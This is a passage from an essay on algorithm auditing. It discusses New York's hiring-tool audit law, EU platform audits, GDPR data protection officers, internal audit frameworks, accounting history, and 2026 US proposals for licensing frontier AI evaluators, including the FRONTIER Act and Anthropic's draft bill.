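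In the example above, the 20 unknown applicants could put the women's selection rate anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120. If the men's rate stays at 50 percent, the women's impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for real audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. When they made the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resemble the known ones in sex and race, the figure fell to 28 percent.

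### Who complied

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find these audits. In autumn 2023 they trained 155 students at Cornell University to search employers' websites, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 that had posted an audit report and 13 that had posted a notice for candidates. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of employers.

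The numbers can't show that nearly every employer was breaking the law, because the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. One company may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it did not. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer was required to have one.

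In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail that rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Their lawyers may have had good reason to advise this, because a low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day and, as far as researchers knew, the city was not fining anyone.

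Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. In 53 percent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts toward the 53 percent if any of them is low, so this contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of these calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff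 reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was advised to send the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells Local Law 144 audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but it would not investigate why so few people complained or set up a process to look for unreported violations.

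The department has since gained money, staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Tougher enforcement could make more employers publish their audits, but it can't do much about a ratio that measures the wrong thing.

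### Europe's yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers much larger companies. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo an independent audit at least once a year at their own expense. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) explain in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that one of these duties is to assess the "systemic risks" of the service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. This assessment includes the company's recommendation and moderation algorithms, so the outside auditor is partly reviewing the work of an internal auditor.

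To count as independent, an auditing firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before it starts, and must promise not to for 12 months after it finishes. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform has to provide all relevant data, let the auditors onto its premises and answer their questions. The auditors keep what they learn confidential and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is anything less than positive, the platform has a month to say how it will act on the auditors' recommendations or justify not following them.

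This is far more access than New York guarantees. But an auditor under Article 37 checks whether a company complies with the Act, while Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger wanted the algorithmist to check whether a prediction was sound. A company might pass the audit even though its software wrongly removed a particular person's post.

Terzis and colleagues fear that the accounting profession will crowd out algorithmists, whereas the accountants at UWCISA had hoped in 2014 that it would help them. Terzis and colleagues expect traditional audit firms to use their standard procedures, and warn that the methods researchers have developed may be lost as a result. Subcontracting and tight deadlines could weaken the audits further.

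I find the warning plausible, although a large firm is better placed to give a platform a negative opinion than a small firm that depends on that platform's fee. The large firm can afford to lose the client, unless it hopes to sell that client other services once the 12 months are up.

### Vague standards and altered data

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, who write on technology policy, warn of "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak or badly defined audit to make a system look accountable. Some audits in New York are good examples. The law there allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. If every group's scores come from the same generator, the groups will tend to look equal whatever the hiring tool does. Another auditor declared that tools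 had "passed" even though it didn't know the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants.

These auditors weren't necessarily breaking any rule. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York left auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Martin Abrams had asked how algorithmists would do their job, and the city passed its law without settling that question. One reply is that lawmakers can tighten the rules as they learn. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file their audits with a regulator, which would publish them in one place and a standard format. This would at least stop companies from quietly replacing an old audit with a new one, but audits based on random numbers would still be worthless.

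Better standards won't help an auditor whose data are bad. Zaccour and colleagues tested this by simulating audits of two models, one that predicted reoffending and one that predicted healthcare coverage. The auditor had one of the simplest tasks in the field, comparing a model's results between groups. In some simulations the auditor saw only summary statistics, and in others the auditor saw records of individuals, with or without the model's outputs.

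Companies often remove details from individual records, or replace them with artificial ones, to protect people's privacy. Zaccour and colleagues found that such measures could increase an auditor's errors so much that the assessment was unreliable.

Small changes made when anonymising data could alter an audit's result. Suppose an auditor receives a sample with only 20 women, of whom the tool selected 8, and the selection rate for men is 50 percent. The women's impact ratio is 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. If the anonymised file shows one more woman as selected, the ratio rises to 0.9, and if it shows one fewer, the ratio falls to 0.7, below the rule's threshold.

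Summary statistics often stay more accurate under privacy protection, since a little random noise hardly changes a large total. But the auditor then has to trust the company to have added up the total correctly, when checking such things is part of an auditor's job. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger proposed the simpler approach of swearing the reviewer to secrecy and leaving the data unaltered. That still seems to me better for a company's paid auditor, but it is harder to extend to every academic or journalist who wants to run a test.

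### Who can call the auditor

The two laws share the proposal's basic idea that an outsider should check the algorithm, but they differ from the proposal and from each other in how the check comes about.

| | The 2013 proposal | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers the audit? | A court, a regulator, a client or an affected person | The employer, yearly, if it considers its tool covered | The law, yearly, for every very large platform |
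| Who pays? | Apparently whoever hires the algorithmist | The employer | The platform |
| What may the auditor see? | The algorithm, the statistical methods and the data | Whatever the employer and its software supplier provide | All relevant data, and the company's premises |
| Can an affected person call on the auditor? | Yes | No | No |

New York's provision for access is weaker than it looks in the table. Most employers rent their hiring tools from software companies, and Wright and colleagues note that usually neither the employer nor its auditor can examine the supplier's system or the data that trained it. The city regulates employers within its borders but has little power over a supplier based elsewhere.

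Both laws address Andrew Oram's worry about harm that nobody notices, because a yearly audit doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The affected person also doesn't have to pay for the audit.

But she gets much less out of it. A woman rejected by a hiring tool in New York may learn from the audit, if she can find it, that the tool selects women at 0.8 times the rate of men. She can't ask the auditor whether the tool misread her own résumé, and Local Law 144 gives her no right to sue. She can complain to the city, but the helpline may not put her through. The credit applicant in Vienna was better served, because a court appointed an expert to examine her own score.

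## Internal reviewers and the attempt to form a profession

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger expected a rejected applicant to go first to the company's internal algorithmist, a post they modelled on Germany's in-house data-protection representative. In May 2018, five years after the book appeared, the GDPR made a version of the German post compulsory across the European Union.

### The data protection officer

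Article 37 of the GDPR requires nearly every public authority to appoint a data protection officer. Companies must also appoint one if their main business involves regularly monitoring people on a large scale, as credit agencies do, or handling large amounts of sensitive information, such as health records.

Under Article 38, a company can't tell its officer how to do the job, and it can't dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and anyone whose data the company holds may contact the officer. Officers may have other duties as long as these don't conflict with the role. The CJEU held in 2023 that a conflict arises if the other duties let the officer decide why and how the company uses personal data.

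German law goes further. If a company was obliged to appoint an officer, it can dismiss that officer only for a serious reason. The engineering company Leistritz dismissed its officer during a restructuring, the officer sued, and in 2022 the CJEU confirmed that countries may add this protection, within limits. Lawmakers evidently didn't want to depend only on the professional ethic that had impressed Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger.

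The officer's authority over predictions is narrower than an algorithmist's would be. Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the officer advises the company, monitors whether it obeys data protection law, and deals with the regulator. If a company wants to use automated profiling to make decisions that seriously affect people, it must first assess the risks and ask for the officer's advice, but management can ignore that advice. The GDPR also requires the officer to have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, but not of statistics.

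If the refused mortgage applicant writes to her bank's data protection officer, the officer can find out whether her file contains somebody else's missed payments and whether the bank owes her an explanation. But the job does not require the officer to test whether 7 percent of borrowers with a 7 percent score actually default.

### An audit before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, describes how a company could do that kind of testing itself. It divides an internal audit into five stages.

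In the first stage, scoping, the auditors ask what the model is for and whom it might harm, and compare the plan with principles the bank has already adopted. If the bank has promised to treat self-employed people fairly, the auditors will test the model against that promise. In the mapping stage, they work out who built each part of the system and whom it will affect. They also interview the staff and start listing ways the model could fail.

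The auditors then collect documents, including a description of the training data and a record of how well the model works for different groups. A missing document is also useful evidence, since it may mean that nobody did the work. In the fourth stage, testing, the auditors try to make the model fail and rank each failure by how likely and how severe it is. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the bank's principles, write a plan for reducing the risks, and file a report that explains what the developers decided and why.

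Auditors inside a company can do all this before the company uses the model to turn anyone down, and with access that outside researchers rarely get, but the company still decides whether to launch. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors may share the interests and blind spots of the people they audit. They also thought a proper audit had to be slow and meticulous, which is not how AI companies usually work.

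### Whether an employee can stay impartial

The newspaper ombudsmen whom Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger cited did not last. The *Washington Post* abolished its post in 2013, the year the book came out, and appointed a reader representative instead. The *New York Times* dropped its public editor in 2017. Its publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., argued that readers and social media had taken over the job of watchdog. The paper may have had plenty of outside critics, but they could not go into the newsroom and ask an editor to explain a decision. Both papers had created the posts voluntarily and were free to abolish them.

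Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2020 audit procedure, led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, while Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant research and was submitted too late for a proper review. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

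This dispute was about a research paper, not an audit, and Google may have had fair objections to the paper. But even by the company's account, its managers decided whether employees could publish criticism of a technology that mattered to its business. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company. A data protection officer in Gebru's position would have had a legal argument against dismissal. An internal algorithmist in the United States would need similar protection, because a vow of impartiality would not bind their employer.

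### The makings of a profession

Parts of the profession that Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger foresaw now exist. In 2025, ISACA, an association of people who audit computer systems, introduced an AI auditing credential for people who hold a recognised audit qualification. Practitioners founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors in 2023 to organise the field and promote common standards.

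Neither body controls who may do the work. Anyone can sell an algorithm audit without the kind of licence that surgeons are legally required to hold. The British government addressed this cautiously in its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, a broader term that covers audits, testing and certification. It planned to bring together a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and work out which skills the job requires, a step that would need to come before any mandatory exam.

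Standards have advanced further, though mostly for the management of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies under an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate means that a company has a suitable system for managing its AI, not that a particular model, such as one used for mortgages, is accurate.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) tries to supply the missing method by borrowing from finance, where auditors check whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules published in advance. It proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor checks an algorithm against a public list of conditions derived from a law or standard. Each condition has to be specific enough for the auditor to say clearly whether the company has met it.

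They wrote such a list for New York's hiring law. One condition is that the company discloses an impact ratio for every disfavoured group. Another is that somebody in the company is accountable for the risk of bias and has enough influence to change the product. The company sends the auditor documents to show that it meets the conditions. The auditor checks that the documents are true, for instance by watching an employee repeat a calculation, and publishes a verdict on each condition.

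The company usually does the testing in this scheme, so an internal audit like the one Raji and colleagues described could supply much of the evidence. Lam and colleagues argue that leaving the tests to the company makes the outside auditor more independent, because auditors may go easy on tests they ran themselves. That is reasonable, but an auditor who starts from the company's tests may miss whatever the company chose not to test. The list partly guards against this by requiring a risk assessment. If the assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should check whether the impact ratio accounts for who reaches that page.

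All six authors have ties to BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, so they know the practical difficulties and have a commercial interest in the method. The method's main weakness is that a fixed condition can be easy to check but require too little, as the one about disclosing impact ratios does.

The liability rules that Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger wanted also depend on standards. A court can judge whether a surgeon was negligent by asking what a competent surgeon would have done, but this test is much harder to apply to algorithm auditors when they don't agree on a procedure. Lam and colleagues see a danger for auditors too, since they could face claims for false assurance with no accepted procedure to cite in their defence.

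### What accountants needed from the law

The history of accounting gives less support to self-regulation than Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger suggest, because much of the demand for auditors came from laws passed by Congress. Accounting firms did develop in a market, and American accountants had professional societies by the end of the nineteenth century. But many companies published little about their finances until after the crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling shares to the public to have an independent accountant certify their accounts, and a second law in 1934 extended regular audits to companies listed on stock exchanges.

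For decades afterwards, accountants largely policed themselves, partly by having firms review each other's work. Enron's collapse in 2001 discredited that system. The energy company had hidden large debts while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. In the winter of the collapse, Deloitte, a competitor, reviewed Andersen's quality controls and passed them.

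Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register and inspect the firms that audit listed companies, set their auditing standards and punish bad work. The Act also barred these firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. So the accounting profession, which Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger held up as a model, had lost much of its power to regulate itself a decade before they wrote. This makes Rob Kitchin's complaint about their faith in self-regulation look stronger.

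There is still a good case for leaving some of the work to the profession. Auditors learn sooner than legislators which tests are useless, and a law can preserve a poor test for years, as New York's has with its comparison of scores to the median. Even after Enron, the United States left the writing of accounting rules to a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, overseen by a public regulator. Algorithmists could likewise develop their own methods while somebody else inspected their work. But accounting's history doesn't support letting a profession that its clients pay decide which of its members have failed.

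### Auditing frontier AI

The argument over who should oversee the auditors has become most urgent for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts to have access to confidential information so that they can verify what the leading developers say about safety and security. These auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can do damage even if it is never sold, for instance if somebody steals it.

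Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best of current practice, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say the third and fourth aren't yet feasible. This admission is useful because the public may take "audited" to mean something close to the fourth level when the auditor has worked at the first.

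They propose outside oversight of auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an auditing firm and a developer. An accreditation programme would certify them, and a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would hold them to government-approved standards. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing, though these organisations would also face the inspections.

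In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would put part of this into law. Obernolte's office presents it as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level.

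"Acceptable" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In a criterion audit, an auditor can check whether a company has published an impact ratio, but two careful evaluators of a model could disagree about whether faster drug research justifies a small chance that the model helps someone build a biological weapon. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with such disagreements by making each evaluator commit to a method. Under the bill, an applicant for a licence has to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, and an official in the Commerce Department must find that they are adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

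The official would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer hadn't acted. This gives evaluators a strong reason to report problems in writing. It also requires a Commerce Department capable of checking their judgments.

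### The dispute over licences

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. It too would require outside evaluators, but they would not need a licence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could be paid by the developer they evaluated, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act.

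After such a report, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, at first for up to 45 days, and the developer could challenge the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. He also objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits.

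New York's experience supports Bullock. Employers there choose their own auditors, who need no licence, and some of the audits were worthless. Developers would also choose their own evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, so evaluators would still compete for clients, but licensing would limit how lenient they could be.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim himself credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of automated AI research. He also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is mainly afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic. The remark is meant as a criticism, but the fear isn't absurd, because an official who decides which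 evaluators get a licence could favour lenient ones or drive out those who annoy the administration. Licensing could also leave developers waiting for approved evaluators, since the field has few evaluators.

These are better arguments for limiting the official's discretion than for having no standards. Anthropic seems to accept part of this. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, although the company's draft would not let the Commerce Department set them. Anthropic has also given a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, what it calls "employee-like access". The team has an insider's view but an outside employer, so the arrangement comes closer than most to solving the internal algorithmist's problem of divided loyalty. But Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, much as the newspapers had appointed their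 ombudsmen.

Some supporters of auditing think even the FRONTIER Act is too weak. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step but warns that oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as they go and the verification is truly independent. Nat Purser of AVERI, where Miles Brundage works, was more enthusiastic, praising the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases while asking for further changes.

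After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft that would override state laws. Hashim reports that the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan AI safety bill, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described as "sweeping". The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.
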